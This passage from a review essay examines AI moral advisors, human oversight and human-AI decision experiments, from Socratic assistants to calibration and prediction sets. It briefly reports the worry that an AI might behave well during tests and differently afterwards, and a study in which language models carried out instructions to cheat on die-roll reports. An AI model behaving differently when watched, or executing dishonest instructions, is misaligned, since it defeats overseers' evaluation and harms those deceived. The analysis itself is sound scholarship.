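Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, reject both this advisor and the more radical idea of letting machines make moral decisions alone. They argue that people do not agree on which ethical theory such a machine should follow. A survey of over two million people from more than 200 countries about driverless cars found that moral judgements varied significantly between cultures. They also argue that a machine with fixed values would prevent the kind of moral progress that turned people against slavery, and that people who merely obeyed it would lose practice in moral reasoning.

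They also claim that no computer can be a moral agent, because it lacks emotional sensitivity. They imagine a man who finds unknown animals that look like mussels. If one spoke to him as he was about to cook it, he might stop, whereas a computer would consider only the features its designers had specified in advance. This is their most doubtful premise, because it fits a program with hand-written rules better than a language model, which can respond to a description of such an animal whether or not it feels anything. Their objections about disagreement, progress and practice do not depend on it.

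Lara and Deckers object that once a user of Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject the results, without understanding how they follow from those values. They also object that the advisor does not encourage her to question the values themselves. They propose a Socratic assistant that would start without a set of values. The user would suggest an answer, the assistant would examine it, and the user would make the final decision.

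Suppose a committee member wants smokers to wait longer for a kidney because they "deserve" it less. The assistant might ask what she means by "deserve" and whether she would say the same about people who ski. It could check her factual claims, tell her how the main ethical theories and common opinion treat the question, and warn her that she has slept badly. After she decides, it could advise her on carrying out the decision. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara later developed the idea into a conversational program called SocrAI.

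An assistant that only asks questions can still push people towards particular answers. *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that checking whether a judgement is ethically plausible seems to require moral content, although Lara and Deckers present the check as neutral information. Their test for consistency has the same problem. If a user justifies one action by everyone's happiness and another by respect for persons regardless of happiness, the assistant would ask for a higher criterion that reconciles the two reasons. Philosophers who believe in several independent values would reject that demand.

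The assistant is also meant to improve a person's reasoning, but better reasoning may not lead to better decisions. A person can answer every question coherently and still reach a cruel conclusion, and an assistant that gives no verdicts would not tell her the conclusion is cruel.

### Deference and understanding

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) uses an example about rain to explain why it matters whether a person reaches a moral conclusion herself. If a friend tells you it is raining, your knowledge depends on his reliability, but if he points to the window, you see the rain for yourself. The paper calls an AI that issues moral instructions an "authority machine" and one that helps users think a question through an "inspiration machine".

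They argue that someone who defers to moral advice may learn that an action is wrong without understanding why. She then cannot explain her decision to others or apply the lesson to a new case, and if the advisor stops working, she is no better at moral decisions than before. She may even get worse from lack of practice, which they call moral deskilling. They think people would defer especially readily to an advisor given their own values, because most people consider those values better than everyone else's.

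How strong this objection is depends on what counts as improvement. Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as better motivation and say that consequences matter less. But if a judge defers to sound moral advice and frees a harmless defendant, he benefits even if she learns nothing. A person's character may deserve priority in private life, but it is harder to see why defendants or patients should accept worse decisions so that judges and doctors can develop their characters.

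Landes and colleagues could answer that a judge who lacks understanding will decide badly when the advice is wrong or the case is new. That is a reason to value understanding for its results, and experiments could test that claim.

They also argue that an inspiration machine need not be reliable. In one of their examples, a colleague's running joke that a biologist has messed up her statistics prompts her to think back and find a real mistake. But an unreliable prompt could just as easily lead her to abandon a correct analysis, and moral conclusions are usually harder to check than statistics. Landes and colleagues accept that an advisor needs enough credibility for people to consider its suggestions, but not so much that they simply obey. Experiments on moral advice offer some evidence on whether people strike that balance.

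### People as unsafe components

All these proposals leave the final decision to a person. Some AI safety researchers question whether that makes a system safe, because people have many of the faults that designers fear in machines. People can be corrupted by power or manipulated by others. Intuitions formed in ordinary life may fail in unfamiliar situations, much as a program may fail on cases unlike its training data. An argument that an AI is safe under a trustworthy person's control is therefore incomplete until someone shows that the person is trustworthy. In the nuclear experiment, a few people launched an unwarranted first strike without AI advice.

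Human intuition can also be a safeguard. Someone who has convinced himself that mass killing would create a better society may still recoil from it, as Huck recoiled from reporting Jim. But intuition is less useful for questions that nobody's ancestors or teachers faced, such as whether it is wrong to switch off a simulated creature that seems to have feelings.

The argument shows that a person does not guarantee safety, which is much weaker than showing that a person makes a system more dangerous. The effect depends on what the person has the power to do. Suppose an AI would approve 1% of harmful proposals and a person 10%:

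- If the person decides and ignores the AI, 10% of harmful proposals go ahead.
- If both must approve and their errors are independent, 0.1% go ahead.
- If both must approve but the person agrees to whatever the AI approves, 1% go ahead.

A person who can only veto the AI's proposals cannot add to the number of harmful actions the AI would take alone, even if his judgement is poor. He may still do harm by blocking actions that people needed. If he can also act against the AI's advice, any of his own faults can affect the decision.

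### Who can judge an AI's values

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue in a post that people must stay involved in supervising AI, at least partly because human values come from humans. The post accompanied the study by Jain and colleagues in which people and an AI checked facts for Google DeepMind. That study cannot support the point about values, because its questions had factual answers.

In a debate that followed the post, a commenter addressed as Charlie objected to the idea that people are "definitionally accurate" about human values. He pointed out that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers when asked to reflect on them. They might even prefer to leave the matter to some non-human process. He argued that such conflicts would be paradoxical if people were always accurate.

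Bridgers and colleagues replied that people can be mistaken about their values, especially under time pressure or with poor incentives, and that "accuracy" may have been a misleading word. They meant that an AI's action cannot be in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. They suggested a way to write an AI's constitution, the principles it should follow. Carefully chosen people would discuss a series of questions, and the AI would turn their answers into a draft and show what the draft implies in particular cases. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms conflict with their earlier answers.

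Charlie answered that a committee is a physical system, so a capable enough AI could predict its verdict. If the prediction was accurate, the committee would not need to meet. He added that real committees are easier to manipulate than a prediction built into the AI's reasoning. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without consulting people. They also warned that values change and that an AI might behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

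The reply from Bridgers and colleagues is a good reason to keep checking predictions against real people, but it does not show that a person should make each decision. They say their argument is mainly about training, evaluating and monitoring AI. Their definition is also hard to apply in practice, because no real committee works under the best conditions. People may be the only source of evidence about human values and still be poor at applying those values under pressure, so both this argument and the one about unsafe people could be right.

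An AI can also share human values and still be morally wrong. Lara and Deckers's example of slavery shows that many people can sincerely endorse a serious injustice. A committee of such people could have confirmed that an AI shared their values, but that would not have made the AI more moral.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Involving a person may ensure that someone can explain and correct decisions, even if it does not improve them. Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, warns that AI support for military decisions can weaken human moral agency through automation bias, over-reliance and a tendency to treat machines as human. He recommends mandatory overrides, training for specific situations, and measures to keep trust in the AI at the right level. An override helps only if the person has enough time and information to use it, and the Patriot crew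 had little of either.

Madeleine Clare Elish describes another danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. There is then someone to punish, but the next failure is no less likely. This does not happen after every accident, and neither investigation of the Tornado shooting put all the blame on the missile crew.

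A hospital that let an AI clear mammograms on its own could still owe patients an explanation and compensation for mistakes. Yet people who argue for keeping a person in every decision often assume that nobody else could answer for it. A person involved in the case can also hear an objection and change the result before the harm is done, but a clerk who must process hundreds of files a day and needs permission to depart from the software's recommendation has little chance to do this.

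Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies give governments false reassurance about using flawed algorithms. He wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

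His first claim does not hold everywhere. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County partly corrected for faulty scores, and the judge in Dane County imposed fewer unnecessary bail orders than the algorithm would have. But most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm. A rule that simply requires a human decision-maker would treat all three places alike, which supports Green's demand for evidence about each arrangement.

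Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

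This argument depends on the doubtful premise that people who are aware of automation bias can resist it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken a course on AI, but ChatGPT's errors still lowered their scores.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt. If both people only compare the photographs, this check has the same weakness as the police line-ups.

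### Synergy as evidence of a reliable process

Ferrario and colleagues ask when a patient has good reason to accept a diagnosis that a doctor reached with an AI. The patient was not there when it was made and cannot compare it with what the doctor or the AI would have concluded alone. The researchers' answer builds on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They treat the doctor, the AI and a fixed way of working together as one process, so the patient is justified in accepting the diagnosis if that process is reliable.

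On this account, past synergy is evidence that the process is reliable, but reliability does not require it. If an AI never made a mistake, no pair could beat it, yet a doctor who always followed it would be perfectly reliable. Synergy does not guarantee reliability either, since a pair can perform better than either member alone and still perform badly. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also ask whether the AI predicts the right thing from suitable information, whether anyone has tested the pair under realistic conditions, and whether the organisation trains its staff, records overrides and checks performance after updates.

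Two of their examples show that some evidence can favour trusting a person and an AI together while other evidence does not. Jack, a student, uses a free chatbot for his mathematics homework. Nobody has properly validated it for the task, but he checks its steps against his textbook and often catches its mistakes, and it sometimes catches his. A classmate has a little reason to trust their joint answers. Clarice, a forensic examiner, compares voice recordings with a validated tool. She and the tool rarely disagree, so working together adds little accuracy, but strict limits on the tool's use, peer review and regular competence tests give a court good reason to accept the results.

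Ferrario and colleagues also weigh synergy against its cost:

net gain = (errors of the better member − errors of the pair) − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement that an institution will accept for each unit of cost. In the earlier example, the AI alone made 10 errors per 100 patients and the doctor with the 90% AI made 8.6, so the pair prevented 1.4. Suppose her review takes two minutes per patient, or 200 minutes per 100 patients. If the hospital will spend at most one hour to prevent an error, λ is 1/60 per minute and the net gain is 1.4 − 3.3 = −1.9, so her review is not worth the time. If the hospital will spend up to five hours, λ is 1/300 per minute and the net gain is 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7, so her review is worth the time.

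Ferrario and colleagues suggest a higher λ for high-risk institutions such as hospitals, where they consider working with an AI expensive. But high risk may equally be a reason for a lower λ, because the more harm an error does, the more time is worth spending to prevent it.

They advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement, since developers would then aim for a relative measure and might neglect the rest of the process. Their alternative is harder to apply because they give no general rule for combining the different kinds of evidence. They say the weight of each kind depends on the context and on the values of the people who use the evidence, so two regulators could read the same completed checklist and disagree about whether the pair is reliable enough.

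The account also applies only where outcomes are known, because nobody can count a pair's errors without them. A hospital could use the account to decide whether to trust a pair's forecasts of how long each patient would live with a new kidney, but not whether ten extra years for one patient matter more than another's six years on the waiting list.

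## Experiments on moral advice from AI

Researchers can measure how advice influences people's answers to a moral question, but they cannot count mistakes when people disagree about the right answer. They usually give two randomly chosen groups opposite advice about the same dilemma. If the groups' answers differ, the advice changed some people's minds.

### An algorithm that imitates criminals

*Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people follow a moral advisor they have reason to distrust. It analysed the answers of 1,593 Americans who imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. Some played a recruiter who thought the stranger was the better candidate but felt obliged to the friend. Others played a prosecutor deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, or a health official filling the next place on a waiting list for kidneys. An advisor told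 them either that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it was not. They also read that nobody would learn whether they had followed the advice.

The researchers varied what they told participants about the advisor. The table shows how many participants favoured the friend.

| Advisor, as participants read about it | Advisor called favouring the friend acceptable | Advisor called it unacceptable |
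|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 43% | 23% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 34% | 20% |
| Algorithm working on an unknown basis | 32% | 21% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% |

Participants ignored the convict but not the algorithm that supposedly imitated convicts. Its advice made about as much difference as the impartial person's.

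Krügel and colleagues suggest that people may follow an unexplained algorithm because it relieves them of a hard choice, and that they assume it is trustworthy unless told otherwise. Relief alone cannot explain the results, since the convict's advice offered the same relief. Perhaps participants thought that somebody had built the algorithm to give sound ethical advice, whatever data went into it. The researchers also ran the algorithm groups before the human groups instead of assigning participants to advisors at random, which weakens the comparison between the convict and the algorithm that imitated him.

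About a quarter of the participants said they would have judged differently without the advice, but more than half thought that most other participants would have. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much advice influences them. The decisions do not prove this, because reversing the advice from algorithms changed the net result by 11 to 21 people in every 100, no more than the share who admitted to being influenced. Participants may instead have overestimated how easily advice influences others, although smaller shifts in opinion would not show in the decisions.

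### ChatGPT's contradictory advice

The algorithm in those experiments was fictional, but Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, used answers from an early version of ChatGPT. They asked it several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes gave arguments for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

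According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think*, 1,851 people then read one of six such answers, three on each side, and judged a version of the trolley problem. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices another person. The advice influenced both those who knew a chatbot had written it and those who thought it came from a human moral advisor.

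This is one of the few cases where showing that advice influenced people is enough to show a moral failing. If the dilemma has a right answer, half of the advice was wrong and moved anyone it persuaded away from that answer. If it has no right answer, the advice still led people to opposite conclusions about the same facts. The result is out of date as a description of ChatGPT, and current models may be more consistent. But the same problem would arise with any advisor whose verdict depends on how the question is worded.

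People who are more uncertain about a dilemma are the ones who most need good advice. Ostermaier said in an interview with Jørgensen (2023), *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*, that they are also more susceptible to ChatGPT's influence.

### Low trust, but some influence

People who follow AI advice do not necessarily trust it. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) compared two kinds of moral advice in four studies with 2,604 participants in total. Utilitarian advice recommends whatever has the best consequences for everyone affected. Deontological advice puts duties first, such as the duty not to kill, even when breaking them would do more good.

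In the first study, 1,008 people in Britain read dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In one dilemma, people hiding from enemy soldiers could smother a crying baby to avoid discovery. In another, someone could divert poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one person. Participants then read a recommendation and a one-sentence justification from a human expert or an AI.

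Participants trusted the AI less than the human, even though both gave the same advice. They were less willing to rely on the AI in future and would have blamed someone more for following its advice. Among participants who agreed with the advice, those advised by the AI were also less confident that they would agree with their adviser again.

The finding about blame can be reconciled with the research on malpractice, which suggests that following a medical AI can reduce a doctor's liability. That research compares following an AI with rejecting it, whereas Myers and Everett compared following an AI with following a person. A doctor could face less risk of blame or liability by following the AI than by overruling it, and even less by following a colleague.

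Participants also tended to distrust utilitarian advisors, partly because they disagreed with them, so the researchers adjusted for each participant's own opinion. In the first study, participants still trusted utilitarian advisors less after this adjustment, even in dilemmas like the one about the gas, where 70% of participants approved of the sacrifice.

The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about helping strangers. In one, a woman had to choose between spending a week building houses for people in need and spending it with her lonely mother, who was recovering from an operation. Only 22% of participants favoured the utilitarian option in these dilemmas. After the researchers adjusted for agreement, utilitarian advisors lost trust for recommending a sacrifice but not for recommending help to strangers.

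The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises its findings as showing that people distrust AI advisors, particularly utilitarian ones. In the adjusted results for the second study's dilemmas about sacrifice, utilitarian advice reduced trust in the human advisor more than in the AI, although the summary could suggest the opposite. Participants were less surprised when an AI gave such advice, which may be why they penalised it less.

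These studies measured what people thought of an advisor, but not whether the advisor changed their minds. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) measured both, with 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants also generally trusted human advisors more, especially when the advice was utilitarian. Yet they tended to move their own judgements towards the AI's advice, particularly when it was deontological.

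One explanation is that distrust affects whether people ask an AI for moral advice more than how they respond to it. The experiments cannot test this, because the researchers gave all participants advice without being asked. A person who distrusts AI might never ask a chatbot about a promise to her uncle, but might still change her mind if she were shown its answer.

"Trust" can also cover several attitudes. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) compared human and AI experts in ethical decisions. Participants considered the human more morally trustworthy but less capable, and they accepted the AI's recommendations more often. They also held the AI less responsible than the human, and assigned part of the responsibility to the people who programmed and sold it.

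These attitudes vary between countries. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a comparison in which participants from OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, were more confident in the abilities of AI advisors, while participants from India were more confident in those of human advisors. The Indian participants were also much more willing to hold the AI, its programmer and its producer responsible. Still, neither group showed much preference between human and AI advice. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that trust in AI is multifaceted and varies with the system, the person and the context.

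Religious people may be open to moral guidance from AI, contrary to the common assumption that they resist it. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports this finding from two studies that surveyed 695 Americans.

### Reasons or deference

Someone who changes her mind after reading advice may have been convinced by its reasons or may have deferred to whoever gave it. The difference matters to philosophers who want an advisor to improve a user's moral understanding. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain designed to tell the two apart. Landes and other colleagues had earlier argued against "authority machines" that people simply obey.

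The experiments used everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then discovers he could get $300 online. The language model GPT-4o wrote some advice favoring the selfish option and some favoring the altruistic one. In the first experiment, 189 people read advice about six dilemmas and believed it came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a doctorate. On a 100-point scale, those who received selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who received altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

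The second experiment tested whether a chatbot's past performance mattered. The 490 participants answered a dilemma, then asked a chatbot about other problems. For some participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who were not doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants.

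On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version −33 on average and the useful one 38. Both versions then gave the same sensible-looking advice about the original dilemma, and participants answered the dilemma again. The advice changed their answers about equally, whichever version they had used. They either judged the new advice on its reasons or deferred to anything that looked reasonable.

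To tell these explanations apart, the researchers gave 663 people selfish recommendations with different kinds of support. Some came with absurd reasons, such as a warning that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The table's figure for good reasons is calculated from the published averages.

| Support for the recommendation | Average change in participants' answers |
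|---|---|
| Good reasons | about 10 points towards the recommendation |
| No reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma | 7 points towards it |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points away from it |

The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice separately and defer to it if it seems good enough. They had not predicted that absurd reasons would push people the other way, so they treat that result with caution.

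The case for deference is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They designed the experiment to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in the final answers, which is almost 9 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit from good reasons. The version without reasons also hinted at one, because it recommended selling the laptop "for more money" and repeated both prices. A participant who then leaned towards the online sale might have been deferring to the AI or reconsidering the extra $100.

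A separate experiment with 1,269 people supports the main finding. In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave participants advice about a dilemma involving a sacrifice, either with or without a justification. Participants accepted justified advice no more readily than unjustified advice, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human moral advisor. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy escape from a dilemma. If so, people were deferring to advice long before chatbots, which only make advice easier to get.

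People in these experiments only partly followed the advice. In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, some participants received a selfish recommendation with either good reasons or no reasons. Their average answer fell from 25 to 17 on a scale from −50 to 50, which was still fairly altruistic.

People may also resist advice because they have already committed to an answer, as the radiologists in the knee study did. In a 2026 dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff tested this with moral decisions. Participants made a first choice, received advice from an AI or a person, and chose again. They were substantially less likely to keep their first choice when the advice opposed it. The effect was especially strong for everyday decisions and for people who had first chosen the utilitarian option in dilemmas about a sacrifice.

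Across four studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference in influence between AI and human advisors. Participants who found the advice more helpful were more likely to revise their decisions. But a person can find advice helpful because it makes an awkward choice feel acceptable, so the advice did not necessarily help them decide well.

### Advice to lie

In experiments on honesty, researchers can check participants' reports against a known standard. Typically, a participant rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports from a large group should average about 3.5. A higher average shows that some people lied.

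Leib and colleagues (2024), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, gave participants advice written by either a language model or people before they reported a die roll. Advice that encouraged lying increased it, but advice that encouraged honesty did not reduce it. This was true of both AI and human advice, and telling participants which kind they were reading made no difference.

Unlike most experiments with dilemmas, this one allows advised and unadvised people to be compared on an agreed standard. Advice to lie made people less honest than they would have been alone, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. A plausible reason is that participants already knew that lying was wrong, whereas advice to lie may have given them an excuse.

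Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, studied people who had a program report die rolls for them. This is delegation rather than advice, because the person gives the instructions and the program acts on them. People asked for more cheating when they could give the program a general goal, such as higher profit, than when they had to specify exactly what it should report. A vague instruction may let someone benefit from a lie without spelling it out. Language models also carried out instructions to cheat fully far more often than human agents did.

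Self-interest can also weaken human oversight. In *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (2023), Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel conclude from their own research that users take advantage of an algorithm's failures instead of correcting them. A taxpayer who notices that software has calculated too small a bill, for example, may say nothing. Most studies of overrides, however, assume that a person who notices an error wants to fix it.

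### Influence and improvement

The experiments with dilemmas mostly show that advice changes people's answers, not that it improves them. Researchers usually decide what the advisor will recommend, so they don't learn how well an AI would decide on its own. Many experiments also lack a group that decides without advice. To test for augmentation or synergy, researchers would have to score the person, the AI and the pair by the same moral standard.

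The friend-or-stranger experiments give a rough idea of such scores. Participants who considered themselves more moral than others leaned more towards the stranger, and Krügel and colleagues infer that participants saw this as the more moral choice. If it was, about 72% of the people who received the convict's advice made the more moral choice. They can stand in for people without advice, because the convict's advice had almost no effect.

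| What the convict-imitating algorithm always advises | Algorithm alone | People with its advice | People without advice (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring the friend is unacceptable | 100% | 85% | 72% |
| Favouring the friend is acceptable | 0% | 64% | 72% |

With the first kind of advice, the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the algorithm alone, which is augmentation without synergy. With the second, the pair does worse than the person alone. In both cases, people gave the algorithm's advice some weight but did not simply obey it. The researchers chose which advice the algorithm gave.

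Other studies have assessed AI's moral advice without testing what people do with it. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes one in which participants generally rated AI answers to moral questions above human ones, considering them more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. They could later identify which answer came from the AI in about 80% of cases. But people may rate answers highly because they are well written or confirm what they already believe. The study also did not measure how well people make decisions with the AI's help.

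A direct test could use each participant's considered judgement as the standard. Each participant would answer a dilemma quickly, answer it again with the AI's advice, and later reach a final verdict after learning all the relevant facts and taking time to think. Researchers could then compare the first answer, the AI's recommendation and the advised answer with that verdict. They would have to keep the AI's advice from influencing the verdict, perhaps by having a similar group reach it without seeing the advice. Otherwise, anyone the AI had permanently persuaded would count as having improved.

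## What a trustworthy AI advisor needs and how it has been tested

Two AI advisors that are right equally often can lead people to decisions of very different quality. They may differ in whether they report low confidence when they are wrong or high confidence every time, and in whether they keep or switch their answer when the user disagrees. Researchers have tested several such features, in some cases by changing only one and measuring the effect on people's decisions.

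### Confidence a person can use

Developers can often correct a poorly calibrated AI, one whose stated confidence does not match how often it is right. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of having a disease, but only 50 have it. The developers run the AI on cases with known answers and replace each confidence level with the observed frequency, so this AI would report 50% instead of 70%. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve from the AI's original scores to the observed frequencies.

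Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that calibrated confidence can still mislead a rational person. They call a person rational if a higher estimate, whether her own or the AI's, never makes her less likely to act. In the table's invented example, a doctor and an AI separately estimate the chance that each of 200 patients is ill.

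| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 50 | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | 50 | 40 |
| 60% | 40% | 50 | 40 |
| 60% | 60% | 50 | 20 |

The AI and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 patients to whom the AI gives a 60% chance of being ill, 60 are ill, and the same is true of the doctor's estimates. The best policy is to treat patients only when the two estimates differ, which gives the right decision for 160 patients. But no sensible doctor would treat a patient when one estimate is 60% and refuse when both are. If she never counts a higher estimate against treatment, the best she can do is treat everyone with at least one estimate of 60%, which is right for 150 patients.

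The AI's 60% is an average of 80% for cases where the doctor's own estimate is low and 40% for cases where hers is high. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The AI would then report 0%, 80%, 80% and 40% for the four groups, and the doctor could make 160 right decisions by treating whenever it reported 80%. They call such confidence values "aligned" with the person's. The method works only if the doctor gives her own estimate first and there are enough records of similar cases. The proof also shows that misleading cases exist but not how common they are.

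Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then tested alignment in a card game with 703 people. In each round, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random was red or black. The AI then gave its probability of red, and the participant could change the guess. Three groups had the same calibrated AI, but the researchers controlled which cards each group saw. In the poorly aligned group, when a pile was redder than the AI's figure suggested, the visible cards made it look blacker than it was, and vice versa.

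Participants whose first guess was the worse one were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the better one if they were in either of the two better-aligned groups. However, these groups saw different evidence from the poorly aligned group, and an advisor's designer usually can't change the evidence people see. A fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the poorly aligned group, but with recalibrated AI probabilities. Recalibration improved their final guesses by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for an improvement was weak when the first guess had been wrong. The researchers expect larger gains from finer recalibration with more data.

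An AI's confidence is also of little use if it is about the same for right and wrong answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) measured how well confidence separates the two, using the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Recalibration usually leaves this value unchanged because it adjusts the confidence levels but keeps their order.

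In one experiment, 110 people watched moving dots for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer before learning the correct one. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs.

| AI's accuracy | How well its confidence separates right from wrong | People before advice | People after advice |
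|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The least accurate AI helped people more than three AIs that were right 11 percentage points more often. People scored 78% with its help, a clear synergy, since neither they nor the AI reached 60% alone. They could follow the AI when it was confident and judge for themselves when it wasn't. If its confidence had been a perfect guide and its errors unrelated to theirs, this policy would have combined the AI's 55% accuracy with their own 57% to give 55% + 45% × 57%, or about 81%, so they came close to the best possible result. The same calculation for the 66% AI in the fourth row gives about 84%, and the people using that AI fell further short of it.

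Each AI had only 21 to 23 users, and the immediate outcome feedback probably helped them learn what its confidence meant. Few real systems are likely to reach 0.99. In Li and Steyvers's tests of older open language models, the values varied widely, and more accurate models often, but not always, had higher ones. A buyer who compares advisors by accuracy alone could therefore choose the less helpful one. If the person can only guess at a task, however, she does best to follow the AI every time, so only its accuracy matters.

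### Handing over a case or narrowing the options

An AI can also act on its own uncertainty by leaving some cases to a person. In a method called learning to defer, developers train a model and a rule on cases with known answers, along with the answers people gave. The rule sends each new case to the model or to a person, whichever is more likely to be right. The model can then specialise in the cases that people find hard.

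With deferral, a rule determines when to trust the AI, so people don't have to judge this themselves. The AI's confidence was a good enough basis for the rule in the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, but not in Xu and colleagues' test.

A prediction set is a compromise between advice and deferral. Instead of recommending one answer, the AI removes the unlikely ones, and the person chooses from those that remain. Developers can build such sets by a method called conformal prediction:

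1. They run a classifier, a program that gives each possible answer a probability, on a set of cases with known answers.
2. For each case, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the right answer.
3. They choose how often the set may omit the right answer, say in 10% of cases, and find the threshold q that about 90% of the scores do not exceed.
4. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

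Suppose q is 0.8. If the classifier gives a blurred photograph a 50% chance of showing a dog, 30% a bear and 12% a cat, the person must choose between dog and bear. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the right answer will be in the set about 90% of the time. Leaving it out less often would require longer sets, which would make the choice harder. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed the method as a decision aid, tested it in simulations and argued that people would not need to know when to trust the AI.

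Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested prediction sets with 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time and unaided people 76.0%. People had to choose from the prediction set in a strict version of the system, while a lenient version also let them pick an answer outside it. They were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive setting of the omission rate.

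The reason, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), is that people using the lenient version sometimes found the right answer when the set had omitted it, but more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. The participants were online volunteers looking at everyday objects, and a specialist might recognise the AI's omissions more reliably.

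The strict version can also make some decisions worse, even if it raises average accuracy. When the set omits the right answer, a person who would have been right alone is certain to be wrong. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm. If the set omits the right answer in 10% of cases, and the person alone would have been right in half of those, the system causes this harm in 5% of all cases.

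Their method estimates this share from people's unaided answers, before anyone uses the system, and finds settings that keep the share below a chosen limit. The estimate assumes that removing wrong options never leads someone to abandon a right answer, which no experiment can fully verify. Using data from two studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so a hospital that strictly limits harm may have to accept less accurate decisions overall.

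The same idea works for a series of decisions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a wildfire on a grid. At each step, an AI scored every possible action, and the system blocked those that scored too far below the best. Depending on the cutoff, players could choose from every action, only some of them, or just the AI's first choice.

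An algorithm can search for the best setting between these extremes by trying several and focusing on the promising ones. With the system's help, players scored about 30% higher than unaided players and over 2% higher than the AI alone. Most of the gain over unaided players therefore came from the AI's skill. Still, this is synergy with an AI much stronger than the players, which most advice experiments failed to produce.

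### Answers that do not follow the user's opinion

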